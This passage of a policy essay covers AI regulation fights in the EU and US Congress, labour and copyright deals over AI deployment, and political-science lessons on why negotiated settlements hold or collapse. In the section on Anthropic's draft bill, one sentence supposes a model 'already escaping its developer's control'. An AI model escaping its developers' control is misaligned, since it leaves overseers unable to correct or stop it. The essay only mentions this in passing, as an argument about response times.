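Lawmakers kept the duties and the separate rules for makers of general-purpose models, and added a ban on AI that creates child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission had wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest, but Parliament and the member governments chose fixed dates. Industry experts do much of the work on such standards, and fixed dates prevent them from speeding up or delaying the duties by changing the pace of that work.

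Companies promised nothing specific in return for the extra time. If the standards are late again in 2027, the companies will have good reason to ask for another delay.

### The price of a federal law

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The ban would have overridden state laws without replacing them with federal rules. In December 2025 President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws.

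Republican states faced the pressure too. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI safety bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

In June 2026, Congress began to discuss a deal in which both sides made concessions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the earlier ban, accepted federal audits and reporting duties. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had wanted more oversight, accepted a broad three-year override of state laws. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, was the first of several competing proposals.

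| Proposal | What happens to state laws | Who could stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Overrides those "specifically regulating" AI development for three years | Unclear, even after a bad audit |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Bars new state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | The Secretary of Commerce, by temporary order |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Overrides state AI laws | The government, subject to challenge in court |
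| Anthropic's private draft, reported by November | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Trahan's revision, 19 November | Overrides only weaker laws | Full text not yet published |

Bullock calls the June draft the best federal framework so far, but thinks its override of state laws would have made it harmful overall. He would accept an exchange in which each federal duty replaced only state laws on the same subject. No existing statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how broadly courts would interpret it. More than 200 state lawmakers warned that technology companies would use the phrase to challenge state laws in court.

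The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, came closer to Bullock's exchange. It would also give developers more certainty about how the government could restrict their models. Anthropic says it got about 90 minutes' warning of the Commerce Department's June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill would let the Secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds.

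Anthropic's draft would limit the government further. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that officials would have to persuade a judge that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but a hearing could take too long if a model is already escaping its developer's control. The draft would also let developers pay their auditors directly. Bullock warns that a similar arrangement in Illinois will lead auditors to compete to give developers the least trouble.

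### Amodei on preemption and liability

On 30 November Amodei took a position more favourable to the states. In passages that thezvi quotes, he writes that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". Anthropic's draft would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting, which is hard to reconcile with this position unless those areas are among the exceptions. He may also have changed his mind after the Democrats' midterm victory made a ceiling less likely.

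Amodei also opposes trading away liability. In his view, AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and complying with an AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. But he rejects the view that lawsuits alone would keep AI safe. Lawsuits would be especially weak against the largest risks, since a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

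Some Republicans would increase liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would let people sue developers without having to prove negligence, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). The Senate negotiators' draft included a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). But by the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) were reporting in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiators might not introduce a bill before the election.

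### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, before Amodei published his plan for pacing, David Sacks accused Anthropic of threatening start-ups with a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to the partisan site Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he attacked a plan he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis, under which a body would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that the delays would let China win.

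The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 tobacco law, and its rivals complained that the advertising limits would protect the company's Marlboro brand, the market leader. But the law also gave regulators powers that health groups had sought for years. A company's support for a law is a reason to read the law carefully, but it doesn't show that the law is bad.

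The FRONTIER Act does not fit Sacks's description well. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it, but only those that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need yearly audits. Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside body would start at $10 billion. Few start-ups would reach either spending level, and the bill does not require approval before release. Sacks's complaint about queues applies better to the approval body he attacked in August.

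His charge is stronger against Anthropic's own draft, though for different reasons. Start-ups would escape most of the draft's burdens, but it would weaken state laws and make it harder for the government to stop one of Anthropic's models. The company may believe these terms are wise, and it would also benefit from them.

### Can a floor pass?

Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws stand and require audits and disclosures about recursive self-improvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will have majorities in both houses when the new Congress meets in January, but their 56 senators will need four Republicans to end debate on most bills, and Trump could veto the result. He has called for a single federal standard, which the revision would not provide because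 states could still set stricter rules. Trahan risks repeating the failure of the 1997 tobacco settlement, when senators changed the bill in reformers' favor until tobacco companies had little reason to accept it.

Industry groups also dislike rules that differ from state to state. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The association assumes this faster adoption but does not demonstrate it.

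If Congress passes nothing, though, companies will face more state laws. Fiefia won a seat in Utah's Senate in November and plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session. Each new state law makes the absence of a federal deal worse for the companies, so they may eventually accept a federal floor strict enough that few states want to go beyond it.

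## Deals with workers and rights-holders over deployment

The laws that Congress and the states are debating mostly govern how developers build and test AI. They offer little to a screenwriter whose studio wants to use it, or to a novelist whose books helped to train it. Such workers and rights-holders have had to make their own deals, usually accepting the technology in exchange for pay, job security or some control over its use.

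Deals with workers and rights-holders over deployment are easier to reach than a pause on development. Money can make up for much of what a worker or an author loses, so both sides can gain from a deal whenever the technology saves the employer more than the people it displaces lose. Compliance is often easier to check too. Dockworkers, for example, can see a new crane. But a union can accept losses only on behalf of its own members. Paying writers or dockworkers would not make a dangerous model acceptable to everyone else, so these deals can't replace limits on development.

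### The dockworkers' bargain of 1960

In the 1950s longshoremen on the US Pacific coast still moved most cargo by hand. Their union had won rules that capped the weight of each load, fixed the size of work gangs and sometimes required men to handle the same cargo twice. Shipping companies wanted to drop these rules and bring in machines. The union's president, Harry Bridges, thought the machines would come anyway and persuaded members to sell their consent while the companies would still pay for it.

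Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could change how dockworkers worked, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they didn't need. If employers and the union disagreed about the crew size for a new method, the employer's number applied until an arbitrator decided. The union could still object to unsafe work or to loads that put too much strain on one man.

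In return, employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund would top up men's pay if the changes, rather than a slump in trade, cut their hours below an agreed level. It would also pay for benefits such as early retirement. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, about one day's share of their yearly payment. A penalty of this size was easy to impose, unlike the destruction of data centres in Plan A.

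The economist Paul Hartman found in *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969) that output per hour rose by roughly 40 per cent in five years, and that much of the early gain came from dropping the old rules. The union complained that employers were working men harder instead of buying machines. According to the transport trade publication AJOT, the union demanded more forklifts in 1963 and employers resisted.

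Trade boomed, partly because of the Vietnam War, and longshoremen had plenty of work. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that the fund still held $13 million when the agreement ended in 1966. The union voted to spend $12 million of it on payments of $1,200 to each of the coast's 10,000 full-time longshoremen. The next contract dropped the guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week.

The union gave up the guarantee just before members needed it. Shipping containers cut the work on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850, according to Waterfront Action, a labour history site. Employers also began using workers outside the union to pack containers away from the docks. The 1966 contract let employers keep skilled men, such as crane drivers, as permanent staff. Until then, the union's hiring hall had shared out the work so that no man depended on a single company.

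On 1 July 1971 the longshoremen went on strike over these changes, their pay and the lost guarantee. A court order sent them back to work for 80 days, but they stayed out for 134 days in all, the longest dock strike the country had seen. They returned in February 1972 with a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered men and a charge on containers packed by outsiders, but employers kept their permanent crane drivers.

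The 1960 agreement had given the coast eleven years without a general strike. It broke down because it protected workers only for a fixed period, while the employers' freedom to mechanise was, in practice, permanent. The two sides have since made the same kind of trade. According to the Pacific Maritime Association (2025), which represents the employers, the union agreed in 2008 to let them automate whole terminals in return for "substantial benefits", and an arbitrator has upheld that right.

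### Cranes on the East and Gulf coasts

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, had vowed to accept neither automation nor semi-automation. In October 2024 its 45,000 members struck for three days and won a 62 per cent raise over six years, which would lift top hourly pay from $39 to $63. But Fortune (2025) reported that the raise depended on reaching an agreement about automation by 15 January 2025. In December, President-elect Trump met the union's leaders and came out against port automation.

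The longshore contract rules out full automation but lets ports install more semi-automated equipment. Employers must add one job for each semi-automated crane, including cranes already in use, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Even with these jobs, the work takes less labour than it would without the technology. In New Jersey the added workers will maintain the equipment, not operate it. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 cranes to its 116, so the rule would guarantee 152 jobs there.

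The ILA's president, Harold Daggett, said the contract gave "full protections against automation". The Maritime Executive presented his claim alongside reports of a compromise. Lloyd's List (2025) reported that the employers also made concessions, giving up their demands on automation in exchange for new wording on technology. Schuler (2025) reported in *Done Deal* that nearly 99 per cent of voting members approved the contract, which runs until September 2030.

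### Hollywood's strikes and the 2023 terms

Before the 2023 screenwriters' strike, the studios rejected the Writers Guild's proposals on AI and offered only a yearly meeting about technology. After 148 days on strike, the guild won what Fortune (2023) called significant guardrails. According to the guild's guide, *Artificial Intelligence*, studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they receive is AI-generated. Writers may choose to use AI if the company agrees.

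The clause with the largest financial effect covers first drafts. A studio can't generate a screenplay with AI and then pay a writer the lower rewrite fee, because the contract treats the writer as the first author. The studio may still use AI, but it loses much of the saving that would have made replacing writers attractive.

The actors struck for 118 days in the same year and won rights to consent and payment when studios make digital replicas of them. Economists at the time estimated that the two strikes cost California's economy at least $5 billion. The writers' guild valued its contract at $233 million a year and the studios' pre-strike offer at $86 million, a difference of about $440 million over three years. Much of the $5 billion fell on camera crews, caterers and other people who had no vote on either contract. The gains covered pay and staffing as well as AI, so the value of the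 AI clauses alone is unknown.

The contracts did not increase the number of jobs. The guild counted 42 per cent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the previous season, a drop caused mainly by the strike and the end of the streaming boom.

### What changed in 2026

Neither union struck in 2026. The writers settled after about three weeks of talks, according to Fortune (2026). Their most urgent problem was a health fund short of money, and the new contract is projected to bring it at least $321 million more over the term. To get this, the WGA agreed to a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one, so its AI terms will have to last until May 2030.

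The 2023 contract left open whether studios could let AI companies train on scripts, and the guild reserved the right to argue that they couldn't. IBC reported that the guild wrote to the studios in December 2024, saying they had done nothing to stop AI companies from taking writers' work. Studios own the copyright in most scripts, so writers depend on them to sue.

Under the Writers Guild of America's 2026 contract, a studio that licenses scripts for AI training must notify the guild and, if asked, discuss the deal, "including remuneration, if any". This rule applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the licence to train a commercial system open to the public. A studio that trained a private model on its own scripts would not have to notify the guild, although the guild can ask about such plans at twice-yearly meetings. The contract gives writers information that could help them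 bargain later, but no right to refuse and no payment.

The actors secured more control over replicas, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Producers will need an actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica if shooting starts in July 2027 or later. When they use a replica that an actor already had, they must pay at least a day's standard rate. They also can't use replicas to replace striking actors who could refuse the work. This last term protects the union's main source of leverage, because a studio that could finish a film with replicas would have little to fear from a strike.

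The actors wanted producers to pay a union fund what a human actor would have earned whenever they used a synthetic performer, an AI-generated character that does not copy a particular person. The studios refused because they had not yet used synthetic performers, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. Instead, a producer who wants to give a human role to a synthetic performer must notify the union, bargain with it and show that the synthetic performer would bring "significant additional value", which the contract doesn't define. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects the process to take about a month and hopes the delay and uncertainty will discourage producers.

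That could work while synthetic performers are a novelty. If they become cheap enough to save a production millions, a month of bargaining will deter few producers, and the result will depend on how arbitrators interpret the phrase. The union can seek damages above what a human actor would have earned, so losing could cost a producer more than hiring one.

### Enforcing the AI clauses

Few disputes over the film and television clauses have become public, but cases under other contracts show how enforcement might work. In 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the news outlet Politico had broken its agreement with its journalists by launching two AI products without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight (Roush, 2025, *Politico/E&E News journalists win AI arbitration case*). One of the products had written live summaries of the Democratic convention in August 2024, and the ruling came more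 than a year later, after the summaries had served their purpose.

In May 2025 the video game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader that spoke to players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice, with the permission of the late actor's family. The actors' union filed a charge with the federal labour board, arguing that the company had, without notice or bargaining, replaced other actors who could voice Vader, according to Libnanews' *Répliques numériques à Hollywood*. The union did not dispute the family's rights. A rule that requires only the consent of the person replicated, or of their family, therefore does not protect other actors who may lose work to the replica.

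### Paying for books already copied

Authors have no union contract with AI companies, so their leverage comes from copyright. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which requires no permission. But he refused to excuse Anthropic for building a library out of more than seven million pirated copies. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. For the 482,460 works that the lawsuit eventually covered, damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion.

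Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work before legal fees, to be paid in four instalments over two years. Authors and publishers usually split the payment for a book equally. The company also promised to destroy the pirated files. The total was about four times the legal minimum and 2 per cent of the maximum. Anthropic had just raised $13 billion, so it could afford to pay, but a smaller company might not have survived.

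The settlement covers only what Anthropic did before late August 2025. It does not license future training, and authors can still sue if a model reproduces their text. But under Alsup's ruling Anthropic may buy a copy of a new book, scan it and train on it, so the settlement paid authors for piracy but gave them no power to refuse training. That could change if another court reads the law differently. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case but suggested that authors could often win if they showed that AI-written books would flood their market. In October 2026 the writers' and actors' unions were still filing briefs on the question in the *New York Times*' lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

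The settlement paid many authors nothing. It excluded books whose owners had not registered them with the US Copyright Office in time, which left out many foreign and self-published writers. It also left out anyone whose books Anthropic had bought lawfully.

### Licensing music for future models

Record companies have settled lawsuits against AI music companies on terms that cover permission as well as compensation. In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, whose software generates songs from written descriptions. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month.

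These deals let the AI companies train new models on licensed recordings but limit what customers can do. Udio agreed to keep songs inside its own service and stopped downloads at once. This angered subscribers so much that Udio reopened downloads for 48 hours. Suno promised to replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026, end downloads for free users, and cap them for most paying users. Artists can choose whether to let the services use their voices and names.

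The limits protect the record companies' main business, since a song that can't leave Udio can't compete with theirs on Spotify. Musicians can't easily tell what they gained, because the companies did not publish the financial terms. Musicians without a major-label contract had no part in the talks, though they will also compete with the songs the new models produce. Universal and Sony continued their case against Suno after Warner settled, so Suno still risked damages for how it built its earlier models.

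### Leverage, expiry and shared gains

| Deal | What the incumbents could withhold | When it ends | What they get from later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific docks, 1960 | Labour and consent to new methods | July 1966 | Nothing beyond the fixed fund |
| East and Gulf docks, 2025 | Labour | September 2030 | A royalty on each container and one job per semi-automated crane |
| Hollywood, 2026 | Labour and consent to replicas | May 2030 for writers, June 2030 for actors | Pay for some replicas, but only talks on training |
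| Authors and Anthropic, 2025 | An end to the lawsuit | Covers past conduct only | Nothing |
| Record companies and AI music services, 2025 | Licences and an end to the lawsuits | Not published | Licence income on unpublished terms |

A strike works fastest when the employer can't wait. When dockworkers in the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck, loaded ships began queuing outside ports within hours, and the union won its raise in three days. Hollywood writers needed nearly five months, because studios had finished films to release and saved money while production was stopped. Technology can weaken both unions' leverage over time. Copyright gives rights-holders more durable leverage, because an AI company that needs their recordings can't use automation to avoid needing a licence. But a single court ruling can reduce that leverage.

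The expiry dates matter for the same reason. The writers', actors' and ILA contracts all end between May and September 2030, and each union will then bargain with whatever leverage it has left. This is another case of the commitment problem, in which employers are the side gaining power. A studio that could produce scripts without writers in 2030 would have no reason to renew its 2023 clauses. Unions can reduce this risk by taking more of their payment early, as the writers did with their health fund, or by asking for a share of future revenue in a contract that outlasts the next negotiation.

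Few of the deals share the savings from the technology. The 1960 fund was fixed, however much employers saved. The ILA's container royalty grows with traffic, so dockworkers gain when a faster port attracts more ships, but not when a crane replaces their labour without adding traffic.

Enforcement is strongest when someone with access to the facts can act quickly. On the Pacific docks, a local arbitrator could rule while the ship was still in port. A court supervises Anthropic's payments, and anyone with a Udio account can see whether downloads work. But a writer may never learn that a producer used AI to draft the notes on a script.

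### Present members and newcomers

Critics of such deals say they protect people who already have jobs at the expense of those who come later. Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower gave a general explanation in *The Insider-Outsider Theory of Employment and Unemployment* (1988). Experienced workers are expensive to replace, and they use that advantage to bargain for themselves, with little reason to consider people who have yet to be hired.

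The 1960 agreement fits this description well. It promised benefits to "all present fully registered" longshoremen, and nothing to partially registered men, known as B men, or to casual workers. B men took the jobs left over by full members and had no vote in the union. In 1963 the union and the employers removed 82 B men from the San Francisco register. The men sued and eventually lost. Full members kept their jobs until they retired, so most of the long-run loss fell on people the ports never hired.

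Hollywood's 2026 contracts have a milder version of the problem. From July 2027 a writer will need to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for health cover, up from $46,759, according to the WGA. The rise most hurts writers who are starting out or getting little work. The guild argues that an average member's cover costs far more than the contributions from such earnings, and that a bankrupt fund would help nobody. TheWrap's *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance* reports that the latest payments from a bonus fund for successful streaming shows will reach about 700 people in the actors' union, which has more than 160,000 members.

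Newcomers might have done no better without these deals, since employers could have brought in the machines and paid nobody. A union would also struggle to get its members to approve a contract that gave their money to outsiders. But some unions have done more for newcomers than others. The 1972 Pacific contract guaranteed B men 18 hours' pay a week, half the full members' amount. The ILA's 2025 contract gives new dockworkers faster raises. The directors' 2026 agreement includes an employer-funded programme to teach AI skills, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, though it helps only people who are already directors. The actors' rejected proposal to charge producers for using synthetic performers might have done more, because it would have brought in money for as long as producers used them, and the union could have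 spent some of it on actors who had not yet joined.

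## Why moderate settlements lose their support

Union members vote on a contract, so their negotiators soon learn whether they can deliver what they promised. People who bargain over political power or AI usually speak for looser groups, whose members can desert a deal or fight it. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly in countries leaving dictatorship or civil war, where many compromises collapsed because negotiators could not persuade their own supporters to accept them.

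### Reformers, moderates and the people behind them

The best-known account is political scientist Adam Przeworski's *Democracy and the Market* (1991). In his model, a dictatorship contains hardliners, who want no change, and reformers, who would accept some. The opposition contains moderates, who would give members of the old regime some lasting protection, and radicals, who would not. In an earlier paper, *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, he noted that people at both extremes care little about risk, while those in the middle try to avoid it. This makes the middle groups more willing to bargain but also easier to frighten out of a deal.

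Przeworski starts with a simple game. The reformers can ally with the hardliners or the moderates, and the moderates can ally with the reformers or the radicals. Each group ranks the results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Reformers side with | Moderates side with | Result | Reformers' score | Moderates' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliners | Radicals | Dictatorship survives unchanged | 2 | 1 |
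| Hardliners | Reformers | Dictatorship survives with concessions | 4 | 2 |
| Moderates | Radicals | Democracy without protection for the old regime | 1 | 4 |
| Moderates | Reformers | Democracy with protection | 3 | 3 |

Whatever the moderates do, the reformers score one point more by staying with the hardliners. The moderates expect this, so they accept the concessions rather than side with the radicals and get nothing, and the dictatorship survives.

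According to student notes on Wikisum about the book, Przeworski thinks a deal can become possible in two ways. The radicals may accept a limited democracy and seek more from within it, or the moderates may come to fear the radicals more than the reformers and offer the reformers strong protection, such as an army that elected politicians do not control.

That second kind of deal holds only if both groups' scores change. The reformers must value a protected democracy at more than 4, or they will stay with the hardliners. The moderates must also prefer a protected democracy to an unprotected one. Otherwise they will join the radicals as soon as the reformers break with the hardliners, and reformers who foresee this will not break with them.

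Both negotiators must also keep their own side from breaking the deal. Reformers have to win over the hardliners or leave them too weak to stage a coup. If they can't, the moderates have made concessions for nothing. Moderates have to persuade the radicals to accept the terms, or at least not to overturn them. Otherwise, the reformers will have given up power to people who never agreed to protect them. Even if both succeed, a later majority can remove the protection, which is another commitment problem.

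In *Democratization Revisited*, a talk published by the Social Science Research Council, Przeworski argues that a ruler who foresaw everything would never begin a transition. If he could still crush protests, the opposition would accept a minor role in his regime, and if he couldn't, he would keep the system closed because the opposition would push for full democracy. Transitions therefore depend partly on mistakes. Before Poland's election in June 1989, a reform-minded communist assured Przeworski that the party would win more than half of the 100 seats in the new Senate, but it won none. A side that agrees to a deal because of such a mistake will regret it once it learns the facts.

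In *Democratization of Eastern Europe* (1992), Hermansson reduced the problem to two players, the regime and the opposition. He found that in a single round, a compromise is stable only if both sides prefer it to ruling alone, as in a stag hunt. He also raised the objection that the two sides face this choice repeatedly.

### Spoilers and outside guarantors

A settlement can also fail because of people who never wanted it. Stedman's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997) defines spoilers as leaders and parties who believe a peace threatens their power, beliefs or interests and who use violence to undermine it. A version published in 2000 distinguishes inside spoilers, who sign an agreement and quietly cheat, from outside spoilers, who usually attack it openly. It also sorts spoilers by what they want. Peacemakers can satisfy a limited spoiler by meeting a specific demand, such as safety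 for its followers. A greedy spoiler asks for more whenever it has little to lose by asking, so peacemakers must also penalize it. A total spoiler wants all the power, so peacemakers can only defeat or sideline it.

The same threat can have opposite effects on two spoilers, meaning parties that try to undermine an agreement. In Rwanda, the United Nations threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless President Habyarimana carried out the peace agreement he had signed. This put pressure on him but encouraged extremists outside the agreement, who wanted the peacekeepers gone. More than 800,000 people died in the genocide that followed in 1994. Likewise, a threat to abandon an AI agreement would deter only those who wanted the agreement to survive.

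The label "spoiler" can also be unfair. GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers* summarises arguments from research that imposed or badly designed peace processes can encourage spoiling, and that a settlement can survive despite spoilers.

In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Barbara Walter (1997) studied what makes such settlements survive, using 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The two sides held formal negotiations in 17 of these wars and reached a successful settlement in eight. Outside powers guaranteed six settlements, all of which succeeded. Without a guarantee, only two of the 11 negotiated wars ended in a successful settlement.

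Walter's explanation is that both armies must disarm to form one country, and whichever side disarms first may not survive an attack. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the rebel armies in Rhodesia, said he would rather his side control the army and his enemies hold every seat in parliament than the reverse.

If guarantees made no difference, the chance that all six would fall among the eight successes is

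C(8,6)/C(17,6) = 28/12,376 ≈ 0.2 per cent.

That is strong evidence of a link, but guarantors may prefer wars that are already close to settlement. Walter's coding also biases the result, because she counted very large foreign forces as a guarantee only if they brought peace. This rule affects two settlements in Lebanon, in 1958 and 1976. Excluding them leaves four out of four against two out of 11, which would happen by chance about 1 per cent of the time. Most historians date Lebanon's civil war from 1975 to 1990, so counting the 1976 settlement as a success is generous.

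Walter thinks a guarantor is credible if it has its own reasons to keep its promise, enough force to punish either side, and some way to show its resolve, such as troops already in place. Weak guarantees worked where the settlement left each side with real power. In Sudan in 1972, the rebels relied on a promise from the Ethiopian emperor, but they also got a regional government and half the posts in the army's southern command. The peace continued after Ethiopian soldiers overthrew the emperor in 1974, and lasted until Sudan's president dissolved the regional government in 1983. In a later book, *Committing to Peace*, Walter argues that warring groups need both an outside security guarantee and a guaranteed share of power in the first government.

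### Four constitutional bargains

Two older settlements that failed and two later ones that held show these problems in practice.

| Settlement | Bargain | Who stayed outside | Shock | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1791–92 | The king keeps his ministers and a veto that can delay laws, and an elected assembly legislates | Poorer men without a vote, priests who refused an oath to the constitution, nobles in exile | War with Austria and Prussia | The king's oath |
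| Russia, 1905–07 | The tsar promises civil liberties and an elected parliament, the Duma, that must approve laws | Revolutionary socialists | A dispute over land, after the government had recovered its strength | The tsar's word |
| Spain, 1977–78 | The opposition gets free elections and accepts a king and an amnesty for the dictatorship's officials | Basque separatists | Separatist killings and an attempted coup in 1981 | The king's authority over the army |
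| Poland, 1989 | The union movement Solidarity becomes legal and contests some seats, while the communists and their allies keep 65 per cent of the lower house | Activists who rejected any deal with communists | Solidarity's landslide | Soviet restraint, and communist control of the army and police |

In France, Louis XVI tried to flee in June 1791, three months before he swore to uphold the new constitution. He left behind a statement rejecting much of the revolution. The moderates needed a king for their constitution, so they claimed he had been kidnapped. In July the National Guard killed dozens of people at a rally for a petition against him. The moderates had used force against the radicals but still could not control the court. They had also voted to bar themselves from the next legislature, so they could not defend their settlement there.

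Louis then vetoed measures against exiled nobles and disobedient priests. In April 1792 France declared war on Austria. The court wanted the war because it hoped foreign armies would restore the king's power, and many of his opponents wanted it because they hoped to expose him as a traitor. In July the enemy commander threatened to destroy Paris if anyone harmed the royal family, which made Louis look like the enemy's ally. Armed crowds stormed his palace on 10 August, and the monarchy fell.

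Timothy Tackett, in *When the King Took Flight* (2003), treats the king's escape attempt as the turning point, which suggests a more trustworthy king might have saved the settlement. François Furet argued in *Interpreting the French Revolution* (1978) that the revolutionaries' idea of a single popular will left little room for compromise from the start. The reaction to the escape fits Tackett's view better, since few people had openly called for a republic before it.

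The Russian tsar, Nicholas II, made his promises during a general strike in October 1905, and they split the opposition. Conservative liberals accepted them, the larger liberal party (the Kadets) demanded more, and socialists fought on until troops crushed an uprising in Moscow. By April 1906 the government had regained control of most of the country and obtained a huge foreign loan. Days before the new parliament, the Duma, met, the tsar issued laws that let him choose ministers without its consent and rule by decree between its sessions.

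Nicholas II dissolved the first Duma after it had sat for ten weeks, when it demanded land for the peasants. The Kadets urged people to refuse to pay taxes or serve in the military, but few did. In June 1907 he dissolved the second Duma and rewrote the election law in favour of landowners, without the parliamentary approval that his own laws required.

Vasily Maklakov, a leading Kadet, later blamed his own party for refusing to work with the government. The party's leader, Pavel Milyukov, replied that the tsar had never meant to share power. Both may be right, since each side's conduct gave the other grounds for distrust. A weakened Duma survived until 1917, and historians still dispute whether it could have developed further without the First World War.

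In Spain, both sides followed through with concessions. A year after the dictator Francisco Franco died, Prime Minister Adolfo Suárez persuaded Franco's own parliament to vote, by 425 to 59, to replace itself with an elected one. The Communist leader, Santiago Carrillo, accepted the monarchy within days of his party's legalisation in April 1977. That October, the main parties agreed to limit wage rises in return for tax reform and social spending.

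The settlement was weakest in the Basque Country, where fewer than half of voters took part in the constitutional referendum. The separatist group ETA killed more than 200 people between 1978 and 1980. In February 1981 armed officers seized parliament, and the king went on television to order the army back to barracks. Charles Powell's *El piloto del cambio* (1991) gives the king much of the credit for the transition. Nicolás Sartorius and Alberto Sabio's *El final de la dictadura* (2007) emphasises the strikes and protests that had made the dictatorship hard to sustain. The two accounts are compatible in Przeworski's model, where popular pressure can make reformers prefer a deal over the old regime.

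Poland's communist leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, got his party to accept talks in January 1989 only after he and several colleagues threatened to resign. In June, Solidarity won 99 of the 100 Senate seats and all 161 lower-house seats open to it. Some Solidarity members then helped elect Jaruzelski president by a single vote. But in August, two small parties that had always supported the communists changed sides, and Solidarity formed a government.

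The terms protecting the communists lasted less than five months. The settlement held only in that nobody returned to force. Solidarity left communists in charge of the army and police and kept Poland in the Soviet alliance, which gave Moscow less reason to intervene. Timothy Garton Ash, whom Hermansson quotes, called the process a "refolution", a mixture of reform from above and revolutionary pressure from below. Critics on the Polish right still say that Solidarity's leaders treated the communists too leniently.

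### How these deals came apart

Concessions can come too late to win trust. Louis accepted the constitution after trying to escape from it. The tsar conceded only when a strike had paralysed the country, so his opponents learned that more pressure might bring more concessions. Democracy Digest's *For democratic transitions* cites a similar case from Iran, where the shah gave power to Shapour Bakhtiar, a liberal he had repeatedly jailed, only when it was too late to save the monarchy.

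Russia shows how a ruler can withdraw his promises once the pressure fades. The tsar needed the liberals in October 1905 but not in June 1907, and nobody could make him keep his word. His opponents would have been safer if they had secured something he could not take back, such as control over the budget, before the strikes ended.

Excluding a group dooms a deal only if the group is able to wreck it. In France, poorer Parisians had no vote, but they lived close to the palace and many had weapons. In Spain, the Basque separatist group ETA could kill people but could not bring down the state, and most Spaniards supported the new constitution.

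Finally, supporters may desert the people who negotiated for them. After July 1791 the French moderates left the Jacobin Club, the main network of revolutionary societies, and most of its provincial branches refused to follow. In Spain, the party of Suárez, the constitution's main author, dropped from 168 seats to about a dozen in 1982. But the constitution survived because every large party had a stake in it by then.

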